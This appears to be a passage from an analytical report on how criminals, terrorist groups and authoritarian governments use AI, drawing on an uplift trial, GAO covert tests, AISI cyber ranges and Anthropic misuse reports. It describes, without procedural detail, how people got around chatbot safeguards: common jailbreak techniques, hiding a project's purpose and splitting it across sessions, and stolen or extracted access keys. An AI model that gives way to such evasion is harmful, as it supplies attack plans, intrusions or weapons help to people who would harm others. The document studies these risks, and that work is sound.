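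That measure was how many people completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without AI (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference that small in either direction.

The result is only partly reassuring, because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 27 and 12 per cent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an AI effect that doubled the odds of success. So AI clearly didn't turn many novices into competent virologists, but it may have helped some of them.

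The separate tasks show signs of this. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached 21 of them. AI helped much less with assembling DNA. People with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things, because models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

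Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate, and found that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore reduce success by about a quarter, though they estimated an 85.5 per cent probability that it helps at all. They hadn't planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a registered result.

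Even a modest uplift matters if many groups are trying. If 20 independent groups each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per year, multiplying that chance by 1.42 would raise the yearly risk of a disaster from 2.0 to 2.8 per cent, and multiplying it by 2.62 would raise it to 5.1 per cent. But the trial measured only single laboratory tasks. The volunteers didn't have to buy equipment, set up a laboratory, join the tasks into one project or hide from the police, as attackers would.

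In other ways the trial may understate what attackers could do. The volunteers worked for an hourly wage and a bonus, and the rules barred them from studying the tasks at home. A committed group could spend years learning to use AI. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram told a researcher they had used AI since 2023. The models in the trial are also out of date, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

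### Why experts might gain more

Before the trial, AI models already outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't make full use of this ability because they didn't know what to ask or when an answer was wrong. Experts can recognize and discard bad suggestions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so some of the necessary skill may be easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

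If this explanation is right, AI widens the gap between beginners and trained biologists. That would increase the danger from state weapons programmes and from people like Bruce Ivins, the government researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, more than the danger from amateurs. The trial can't confirm this explanation, because no experts took part. It also didn't include people with intermediate expertise, like the virologist who ran Aum's biological programme. AI might help such people most, because they know enough to question its answers but still have a lot to learn.

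AI developers have to decide how much help is dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes an update to the threshold for novel weapons. These thresholds roughly match the distinction between novices and experts. Copying a known weapon takes instructions and practice, which a model might partly supply to amateurs. Inventing a new one takes original research, so a model's help is most useful to people who already have training and a laboratory. A model below the threshold for novel weapons could still be dangerous if a terrorist group used it, while one that crosses the threshold might mainly strengthen a state.

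Anthropic sets these thresholds and judges whether its own models have crossed them. It can test models before outsiders have access, but it also has a commercial interest in the result. Good evidence from hands-on laboratory studies is scarce. Hong and colleagues found that earlier studies of this kind, including one by Anthropic in 2025, had ten participants or fewer, were short, or both. Their own trial is more independent, but one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board and commented on the trial's design, but had no authority over it.

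### A plan for an attack

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, released the results of a different kind of test. In the spring its investigators had asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with terrorist attacks. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), two of the chatbots produced information for bombings meant to kill many people and two for attacks on the electricity grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours. The chatbots' safeguards responded, for instance by refusing requests, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. GAO did not reveal which chatbot had produced which plan.

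Investigators then checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of information technology and cybersecurity audits, said a bomb squad commander had confirmed the explosives would work. Other details in the plans were wrong. One plan was set for a date with no event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* mentions misplaced roads and high walls that would have hidden the targets.

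GAO's test is good evidence that the safeguards on popular chatbots were weak in spring 2026, but it can't measure uplift because it had no comparison group. GAO wrote in its summary that the information "wasn't new" and that the chatbots assembled it within hours "rather than weeks or months". But when Anthropic questioned whether AI offered any advantage over ordinary searching, GAO answered that measuring a gain in speed was outside the scope of its work, so "weeks or months" looks like a professional estimate rather than a measurement. A fair test would have given a second team the same assignment with a search engine instead of chatbots.

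The investigators weren't novices either. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* notes that they based the plans on the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that GAO's report did not always make clear which details came from ChatGPT. Someone with no experience investigating attacks might have got less from the same chatbots or missed their mistakes.

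GAO assessed whether the information could help somebody plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed. Walsh pointed out that AI can't go to the store for you. An attacker still has to obtain materials, assemble a working device and avoid arrest, and could fail or be caught at any of these steps. Better planning probably helps an isolated attacker more than an established terrorist group, which may already have people who have planned attacks, but GAO didn't compare the two.

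Later models may refuse more often. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that GAO tested Claude 4, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Flash and models from the GPT-5 series. OpenAI later reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said it generally got more refusals and safer alternatives, but nobody outside the company had verified this. Even a large improvement would not affect people who use open-weight models.

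### Breaking into simulated networks

In hacking, AI can do the work itself instead of giving advice. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practice attacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts without passwords and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

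In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10. In May AISI published higher figures, 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so ten attempts are too few to show which of the two models was better.

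The Last Ones had no active defences, which matters a great deal in a 32-step attack. If a security team had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and expelling the intruder at each step, the intruder would have a 0.95^32, or about 19 per cent, chance of escaping notice throughout. A model that completed 60 per cent of its attacks on the undefended network would then complete only about 12 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, but the calculation shows how even unreliable defenders can stop most long attacks. A persistent attacker could still get through, since ten independent attempts would have about a 70 per cent chance of at least one success, unless an early failure put the defenders on their guard.

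AISI acknowledged in May that its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended company systems. It then built harder ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, covers the hardest so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

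This makes it much harder to dismiss the earlier results as attacks on undefended networks. Real companies still differ in what they connect to their networks and how fast their staff respond to alarms, so we can't estimate the success rate of real attacks from success on a single range. But many real networks are no better defended than The Last Ones. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services in February to get into devices with weak passwords.

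An AI system that can carry out an attack by itself narrows the skill gap between hackers, since someone who couldn't manage any of the 32 steps could in principle order the attack and wait. Money still matters, because the best models got further on The Last Ones with more computing. In the earlier tests, they had not reached a limit even at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A state can pay for thousands of long attempts, while a criminal gang may be able to pay for only a few. A large company can also use a model to attack its own network and fix the weaknesses it finds.

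AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what a thief, an insider or a government with full access might do, rather than what an ordinary customer could. If open-weight models reach the same level, the difference between these groups will largely disappear.

Tests of AI hacking go out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend. The laboratory trial is older than any of these tests, but AI's help to novice biologists may not have grown at the same rate, because software can repeat a failed attack immediately, while a novice whose cells have died has to grow more before trying again.

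### Finding people and steering drones

Armies and intelligence agencies employ specialists to find people and make weapons more accurate. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports tests of whether AI can do some of this work. In one test, models estimated where people had taken 6,000 outdoor photographs shared online. In another, they estimated where 1,697 Twitter users lived from a week of their posts. In a third, they wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle and improved it after each of a limited number of flights. One of the models was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer.

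| Model | Typical error, photographs | Typical error, posts | Drone hits, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20.1 km | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 20.9 km | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 21.7 km | 20% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 26.4 km | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31.3 km | 0.7% |

The typical errors are medians. For comparison, the best players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places from street images, have a median error of 151 km, but they saw different pictures and could rotate the view to see more of the scene.

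The differences between models affect who gains. Kimi K3 was almost as good as the leading models at locating people from what they wrote, so anyone with the hardware to run it can have most of this ability. With the drone, Opus 5 scored more than 12 times as many hits as Kimi K3, which gives people with access to the best models a considerable advantage. But even Opus 5 missed four times out of five, and no model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys. Anthropic also notes that a simulation can't replace tests with real hardware, and that access to materials and manufacturing equipment will still limit who can build such weapons.

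Anthropic expects both small groups and well-resourced actors to benefit, because the cost of labour has protected most people from being tracked. In another of its tests, Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to analyse a collection of invented social media posts that a person would need two and a half hours just to read. Actors with more files to analyse gain far more from this. A stalker or terrorist with one target would save over two hours, while an authoritarian ruler with similar files on a million citizens would save about 1,250 years of full-time reading.

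Anthropic designed these tests, ran them and scored its own models. It concluded that developers need safeguards on their platforms. That conclusion suits Anthropic, which keeps its models on its own machines while some of its rivals give theirs away. But it also reported that its own models were the most useful for tracking people and steering drones, which doesn't help its image.

Vals, an independent evaluator, tested a different military skill, identifying targets. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, models from eight companies often mistook civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers for military targets in simulated scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 picked out a school in Iran as a target more often than any other model. Anthropic replied that Vals had tested image recognition rather than competence in real operations. Errors like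 these should stop an army that answers to courts from relying on such a model to choose targets, but they would matter much less to a terrorist willing to kill civilians.

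## Documented use of AI by criminals and terrorist groups

Finding out how criminals and terrorists have actually used AI is harder than testing what it could do for them. Most of the evidence about criminals comes from AI developers, who can examine customers' requests and close the accounts of those who break the rules.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some were run by governments and others by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. One French-speaking affiliate ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access keys that programmers had left in the code. Another broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.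 That affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. At an airline, they got into systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. In one intrusion, they used a single stolen token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic adds that the operators often didn't understand the networks they had entered and left the details to the AI.

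In another case, one French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026, apparently not for money. The activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw, which worked on at least four websites. The stolen data included about 140,000 records detailing people's political opinions, and the activist built a search engine for exposing individuals.

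Anthropic believes that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. This is an investigator's judgement that can't be tested directly, because nobody can rerun the same break-in with the same hacker and no AI. But a lone activist working through several stages of an attack is consistent with the results on simulated networks.

### Old crimes with fewer people

None of these offences is new. Hackers stole data and demanded payment long before they had AI, and Anthropic accepts that this criminal economy already existed but says AI has increased its scale and severity. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes an earlier case in which one criminal automated essentially every part of an extortion scheme, including by having Claude study the victims' stolen financial records to decide how much to demand.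 A gang that included an accountant could have carried out the same scheme without AI.

AI has changed fraud in a similar way. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints from the public, says people have doctored video and audio for decades. AI makes convincing fakes cheap enough for ordinary criminals, who clone voices to pose as a relative in distress or a chief executive ordering a payment. It also lets them hold thousands of conversations with victims at once, each of which appears unique.

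The most lucrative fraud, however, already used very cheap labour. Fake cryptocurrency investments cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI says the culprits are largely organised gangs in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work. Because these gangs pay their workers almost nothing, they save less by replacing them with AI than a legitimate call centre would, but they no longer risk workers escaping and talking to the police.

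The newest element is the theft of access to AI. A criminal can sell a stolen key to an AI account or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense and in the owner's name. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A different group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly connected its customers to another model and stole their passwords. Even this has precedents, since criminals have stolen phone service and computer time in much the same way.

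The practice of having AI agents run most of an attack has spread quickly. Anthropic first documented it in November 2025, in a suspected state-backed campaign, and by August 2026 had found it among every class of attacker it investigated. These criminals could copy the method using models already on sale, without training their own.

Still, the elaborate cases are unusual. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3 per cent of them had used AI to write malware, but only 6.5 per cent, or about 54 accounts, had used it to help them move through a network they had broken into. Most of these users seem to have relied on AI to write code rather than to carry out a whole attack.

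### What the totals show

The FBI's figures don't show that losses from crime have grown faster since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. We might expect faster growth if AI had transformed crime.

| Year | Reported losses | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
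| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Losses grew fastest in percentage terms before criminals had modern chatbots. In dollars, the last two increases were the largest, at just over $4 billion each. AI may have contributed to them, but losses were already rising so steeply that we can't tell from these figures how much they would have risen without it.

In 2025, the FBI separately counted complaints that mention AI for the first time. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 per cent of all reported losses. Even if no AI-related fraud had existed in 2024, these complaints would account for only about a fifth of the increase in losses in 2025. The true share must be higher, though nobody knows by how much, because a victim fooled by a cloned voice or a machine-written message may never find out.

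AI-related complaints also involved larger losses, averaging about $40,000 against $21,000 for all complaints. This is mostly because many of them concern investment fraud, where losses are usually large. Within investment fraud the gap is proportionally smaller, at about $145,000 against $118,000. AI may make victims hand over more, or richer gangs may be more likely to use it. People who lose large sums may also look harder for an explanation, and so be more likely to cite AI.

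The Consumer Federation of America has tried to account for victims who never file a complaint. It estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's figures, so they imply the same AI-enabled share of about 4 per cent and provide no new evidence of how much AI contributed.

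Phishing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over rose 17-fold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. Anyone could use a chatbot to write a polished email during this period, but a change in how people file complaints, or how the FBI sorts them, seems at least as likely an explanation as AI. No other type of complaint from this age group increased nearly as much, and half of the rise in phishing complaints came in a single year.

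Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, shows more clearly how AI could help attackers without making them richer. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Claimed attacks rose by 50 per cent in 2025, but only 28 per cent of victims paid, the lowest rate on record. Chainalysis had found $820 million in payments for 2025, compared with $892 million for 2024. However, the 2024 figure started at $813 million and grew as the company traced more payments, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* notes that the 2025 total could end up slightly above the 2024 total.

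If the final figure is $900 million, ransomware gangs earned almost exactly what they had the year before from 50% more claimed attacks, so their income per attack fell by about a third. Chainalysis attributes the fall to companies recovering better, regulators discouraging payment and police breaking up several large gangs. The smaller gangs that replaced them often write malware so badly that victims can unlock their own files.

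AI may have had more effect on the price of access to company networks. Some criminals specialise in breaking into companies and selling the access, and the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Chainalysis thinks AI and software that collects passwords in bulk are helping to industrialise this trade. But a gang that gets into a network cheaply still has to frighten the victim into paying and then launder the money, and those stages limit what it can earn.

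Ransom payments also leave out most of the damage. The FBI recorded only $32 million in ransomware losses for 2025, because its figure normally excludes lost business and repairs, and some victims report no amount. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover alone did over $2.5 billion in economic damage, nearly three times the year's total ransom payments. So crime could be doing more harm even if criminals earn no more from it. We can't tell from these totals how much of that harm is due to AI, and the FBI's 16 ransomware complaints that mention AI, with reported losses of zero, are too few to help.

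### Boko Haram

No complaint centre collects victims' reports about terrorist groups, so researchers rely on interviews with members. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports on a study by Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher. In summer 2025 and early 2026, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. They came from both of the movement's rival factions, one of which belongs to Islamic State. According to ADF Magazine, they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024.

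In *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says it is hard to get people to talk about the subject, and that she managed it because she had worked on the group for almost a decade and built up trust. Her interviewees were not a random sample. They had all left the movement, survived and agreed to speak, so they may differ from those who stayed.

They told Juelich they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. She writes in Homeland Security Newswire that AI helped them operate captured weapons, make bombs more lethal, think up tactics, keep their activities secret and work out why attacks had failed. Some said it had been important in helping them learn to arm drones. Other uses included advice on jumping motorcycles over defensive trenches. Both factions had got around some of the chatbots' safeguards.

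Juelich told AFP that the militants had set up dedicated AI units and ran training in using chatbots, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Foreign trainers gathered senior members in a room and demonstrated the technology on a big screen. Al Qaeda learned suicide bombing from Hezbollah in a similar way, but adopting a chatbot disrupts a group far less because it takes only a phone and someone to explain it. Boko Haram dates from the early 2000s, so being a new group can't explain how quickly it adopted AI.

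"Trial and error can kill you," a former commander told Juelich. "AI gives you accuracy." Advice might be more useful to a bomb-maker, who may not survive a first mistake, than to the novice biologists in Hong and colleagues' trial, who could grow more cells if theirs died. But models also make mistakes, and Juelich could not interview any members killed by bad advice. This alone would make AI look more accurate than it was.

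The interviews are strong evidence that Boko Haram used AI. People from rival factions described similar practices, and Juelich spoke to most of them more than once or at some length, averaging about two interviews each. The interviews are much weaker evidence that AI made the group more dangerous, which HSToday says the study does not measure exactly. Fighters who had AI also had the internet, foreign instructors and years of experience, and they may credit AI with results that came from these. A former member might also exaggerate to interest a foreign researcher, or blame AI for an idea he doesn't want to admit was his own. The laboratory trial showed that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, even when they have no reason to mislead.

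Parts of these accounts could be checked. Military records might show whether Boko Haram's bombs failed less often after 2023, or whether its drones became more accurate earlier than those of similar groups without AI training. Police could compare the accounts with phones they have seized, and AI developers could look for the conversations, if they still have them. Without such checks, the claim that AI improved the group's attacks is plausible but unproven.

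Juelich doesn't claim that these uses have come close to the mass-casualty attacks that AI companies and intelligence services fear. She worries that small gains add up and may lead to new abilities, as she thinks happened with drones. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues described a similar path from early adoption to breakthrough. If most of her interviewees left in 2024, they were describing models that are very weak by today's standards, and their former comrades may since have learned more.

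### Rockets in Yemen

In the same article, Juelich says the Houthis, the armed movement that rules much of northern Yemen, used Anthropic's coding tool to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic, which found the case, describes a cell of people "based in northern Yemen" in its report and does not name the Houthis. Juelich's attribution is an inference, though a plausible one, because few others there could run a rocket programme.

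The cell was working on a guided rocket and longer-range missiles, one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It used Claude Code in place of human software engineers, running several copies at once and giving each a job, such as writing the software or checking another copy's work. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests, partly because the cell hid the purpose of the work and split it across many sessions.

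The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, its members returned to Claude to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon. It banned their accounts, but by then they had built simulation tools that could run offline without Claude.

Anthropic says that in all the cases where people used Claude to develop weapons, they already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. The Houthis, if it was them, had fired missiles at Israel long before this. AI did the work of programmers, who may be hard to hire in a country at war, for an organised programme. This is closer to helping experts than to turning amateurs into rocket engineers. We don't know how much it sped up the work.

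The case is also hard to classify as the work of either terrorists or authoritarian rulers. Several governments list the Houthis as terrorists, but they also collect taxes and command an army, so this could count as either the most advanced terrorist use of AI on record or another state weapons programme.

### Offenders nobody counts

An AI developer sees only what happens on its own service, so people who run open-weight models never appear in its reports. Criminals who use stolen keys are also hard to spot, because their requests appear to come from the keys' owners. The activist who attacked European parties ran the whole campaign with stolen keys for a month. Even ordinary accounts can escape notice, as they did during the GAO test.

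Two kinds of selection affect how often skilled offenders appear in published cases. Companies are less likely to catch them, but more likely to publish their cases if they are caught. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 offenders use a company's model and 100 of them are skilled. The company bans 5 of the skilled offenders and 450 of the others, so skilled offenders are 10 per cent of all offenders but about 1 per cent of the banned accounts. If the company then reports on all 5 skilled offenders and 5 of the others, skilled offenders make up half of the published cases. Anthropic says that its published cases aren't typical and that it chose the most notable and novel.

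The organisations that report these crimes also have reasons both to publicise them and to keep quiet. Anthropic can use such a report to show that it is vigilant and to support its argument that powerful models need safeguards. Police forces want budgets, and Chainalysis sells the tracing services that its figures advertise. But a company looks bad when it admits that its model helped a rocket programme, and Anthropic admits several times in its report that its safeguards failed. Businesses often hide break-ins from customers and shareholders. All these sources miss offenders who succeed without being noticed, but it is otherwise unclear whether they overstate or understate criminal use.

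Comparing similar offenders who did and didn't use AI would give better evidence. Investigators could use seized computers to record whether AI played a part in every fraud case they solve, instead of relying on victims to guess that it did and mention it. The resulting estimate of the share of fraud that involves AI would still miss offenders who aren't caught.

### What these offenders have decided

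No criminal or terrorist group in these cases came close to building the strongest AI, but one Russian-speaking criminal tried to gain access to it. The criminal had previously robbed hotel-booking and financial technology companies, in one case seeking between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for stolen data. The criminal then tricked one AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys, and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in the hope of reaching an unreleased Claude model. More than a dozen approaches failed. Success would probably have meant using the model on Anthropic's machines until someone noticed, rather than obtaining a copy. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with its most capable lines of models, Fable and Mythos, and credits its safeguards, but it could also have failed to detect the misuse.

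The amount of harm criminals do is a better argument that they could be decisive, but their effect on the economy is small. The losses Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 equal less than a tenth of one per cent of the country's yearly output, and the Consumer Federation's much higher estimate comes to about half of one per cent. These losses are miserable for the victims and costly for everyone, but they don't stop the leading AI companies from building what they like. The harm that terrorists have done with AI can't be measured from interviews. None of the documented cases, criminal or terrorist, caused irreversible harm on the scale that Nick Bostrom has in mind.

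Criminal and terrorist uses of AI have prompted some response, mostly aimed at crime rather than AI. The American government has issued an executive order on cybercrime and foreign scam centres, and the FBI says its operation against cryptocurrency fraud has saved potential victims more than $500 million since 2024. Anthropic has added filters for requests about powerful explosives and weapons development. These measures make particular abuses harder but do not slow or redirect frontier AI development. A senator promised hearings on AI and terrorism because government investigators had shown what information they could get from chatbots, not because of an attack.

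## Use of AI by authoritarian rulers and by insiders seeking power

Criminals and terrorists lack the money or the organisation to build frontier models. Some authoritarian rulers have both. They also have police forces and armies, and no court can stop them. These rulers are therefore the strongest case for the claim that hostile actors will decide how the singularity unfolds.

Using a published index helps us avoid calling a government a dictatorship just because we dislike it. Each year Freedom House, an American organisation, scores countries on political rights and civil liberties and rates them Free, Partly Free or Not Free. It rates China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Mali as Not Free. The ratings don't simply follow alliances, since the Emirates are a close partner of the United States. These governments differ greatly in what they can do with AI. Chinese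 companies train some of the world's best models, while Mali's security authorities relied on one consultant using an American model.

### Protests and facial recognition in China

The most careful evidence that AI helps autocrats stay in power concerns facial recognition rather than chatbots. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Chinese local governments buy facial recognition in response to protests, whether the technology then prevents protests, and how the contracts affect the companies that win them.

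The researchers counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, using GDELT, a database that extracts events automatically from news reports. They then searched almost three million government contracts for sales by 7,837 facial-recognition companies and found about 28,000 contracts with the police and other security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

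Prefectures, the level of government below a province, bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The unrest may not have caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city may have both more protests and more money for technology.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether protests lead police to buy facial recognition. A thunderstorm can affect whether people protest, but it gives a police department no obvious reason to buy the technology. If purchases rise after weather that favours protest, the protests are probably the cause. Weather only matters when people are ready to protest, so the researchers combined it with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors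 from 18 weather measures and their combinations, which made it harder for the researchers to pick predictors that gave the result they wanted.

The estimated effect of unrest on purchases was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. But the procedure splits the data at random, and across 100 splits the median estimate was 0.24. So unrest seems to lead to purchases, but the effect may be no larger than the simple comparison suggested.

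Finding out whether the technology works is harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so places with a lot of it may have more protests even if it prevents some. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually leads to protests has less effect where the police already own more AI. In simplified form, their model is

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather)

where c measures how far AI changes the effect of the weather. They estimated b at 0.92 and c at −0.23. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, the effect of protest-friendly weather is 0.92. In one with a standard deviation more AI, it is 0.69, or a quarter less. Where the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

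Good management probably doesn't explain the results. A well-run prefecture might buy more technology and also give people less to protest about, but AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. Some doubt remains because police forces don't acquire AI at random, even though the weather is random, and the estimate of a quarter is only just statistically significant in some versions. News reports are also an imperfect record of protest in a country that censors its press, but censorship probably doesn't explain the results, which were similar for protests, demands and threats despite their different political sensitivity.

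Police forces that bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and more of their new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. If AI lets police forces operate with fewer officers, rulers may depend less on people to carry out their orders.

### What the companies gained

Facial recognition in China seems to be an exception to what economists have usually expected, which is that autocracies will be bad at innovation. They expect this because rulers fear changes that might weaken them, and entrepreneurs have less reason to build something that the state can take away. Beraja and colleagues studied companies whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture with above-average unrest. Over the next two years, these companies produced about ten more software programs than they otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. About five of the ten were for commercial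 customers.

The companies hadn't been growing unusually fast beforehand. They also mostly did better than companies whose first contracts came from other public bodies in places with similar unrest, although one version of this comparison was too imprecise to confirm it. They were three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large difference in an industry where few companies export. A likely reason is that police work gave them access to huge amounts of video and images of faces, which they could use to improve their other products.

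Spending on repression thus funded innovation, which made repression more effective. Beraja and colleagues call this cycle "AI-tocracy", though they don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

I doubt the cycle works as well for frontier language models. The police have pictures of faces that a private company would struggle to collect, but language models learn largely from text that companies can get without police help. Training them also takes enormous amounts of compute. The study counted new programs, most of them small advances, and couldn't show whether facial recognition drew talent away from other kinds of AI.

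### One analyst instead of a department

Language models add the ability to read and write reports. Anthropic's 2026 account of misuse describes an operation in China that collected information on religious leaders, including Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. A single office used Claude to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had previously taken many teams of analysts. The office's standard form had a space for anything the authorities could use as leverage over the person being investigated.

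Another operator, who knew no Arabic, tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghurs in the new Syrian army. Claude organised messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, wrote to possible recruits in Syrian dialect and translated their replies as they arrived. The operator looked for people who were short of money or had relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, where Chinese police could pressure the family. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that this operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

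In Iran, a surveillance organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year used Claude to analyse about 155,000 tweets. A separate unit built a browser extension that collected the identities of social media users. A consultant for Mali used Claude to design a system that could intercept communications on all the country's mobile networks.

The case from Mali is the clearest example of how AI could help a poor state, but such a state could also buy surveillance software. One of the accounts Anthropic banned apparently belonged to S2T, an Israeli-Singaporean company building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. Freedom House rates Israel as Free, so a government's rating does not reliably indicate where its surveillance tools come from.

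The evidence on censorship is thinner. A Chinese contractor had Claude process 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, score them for political sensitivity and rewrite them for officials. Claude changed "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and put phrases such as "human rights violations" in quotation marks. A few clerks could have done this work, and its purpose was to brief officials, not to hide news from the public. But a censor could use the same kind of scoring to decide which of millions of posts to delete, which would be too much work for clerks.

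Rulers also use AI to influence people abroad. With high confidence, Anthropic linked one operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operation ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, copied the identity of a real human rights organisation and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the United Nations. Anthropic could not confirm that anyone delivered it.

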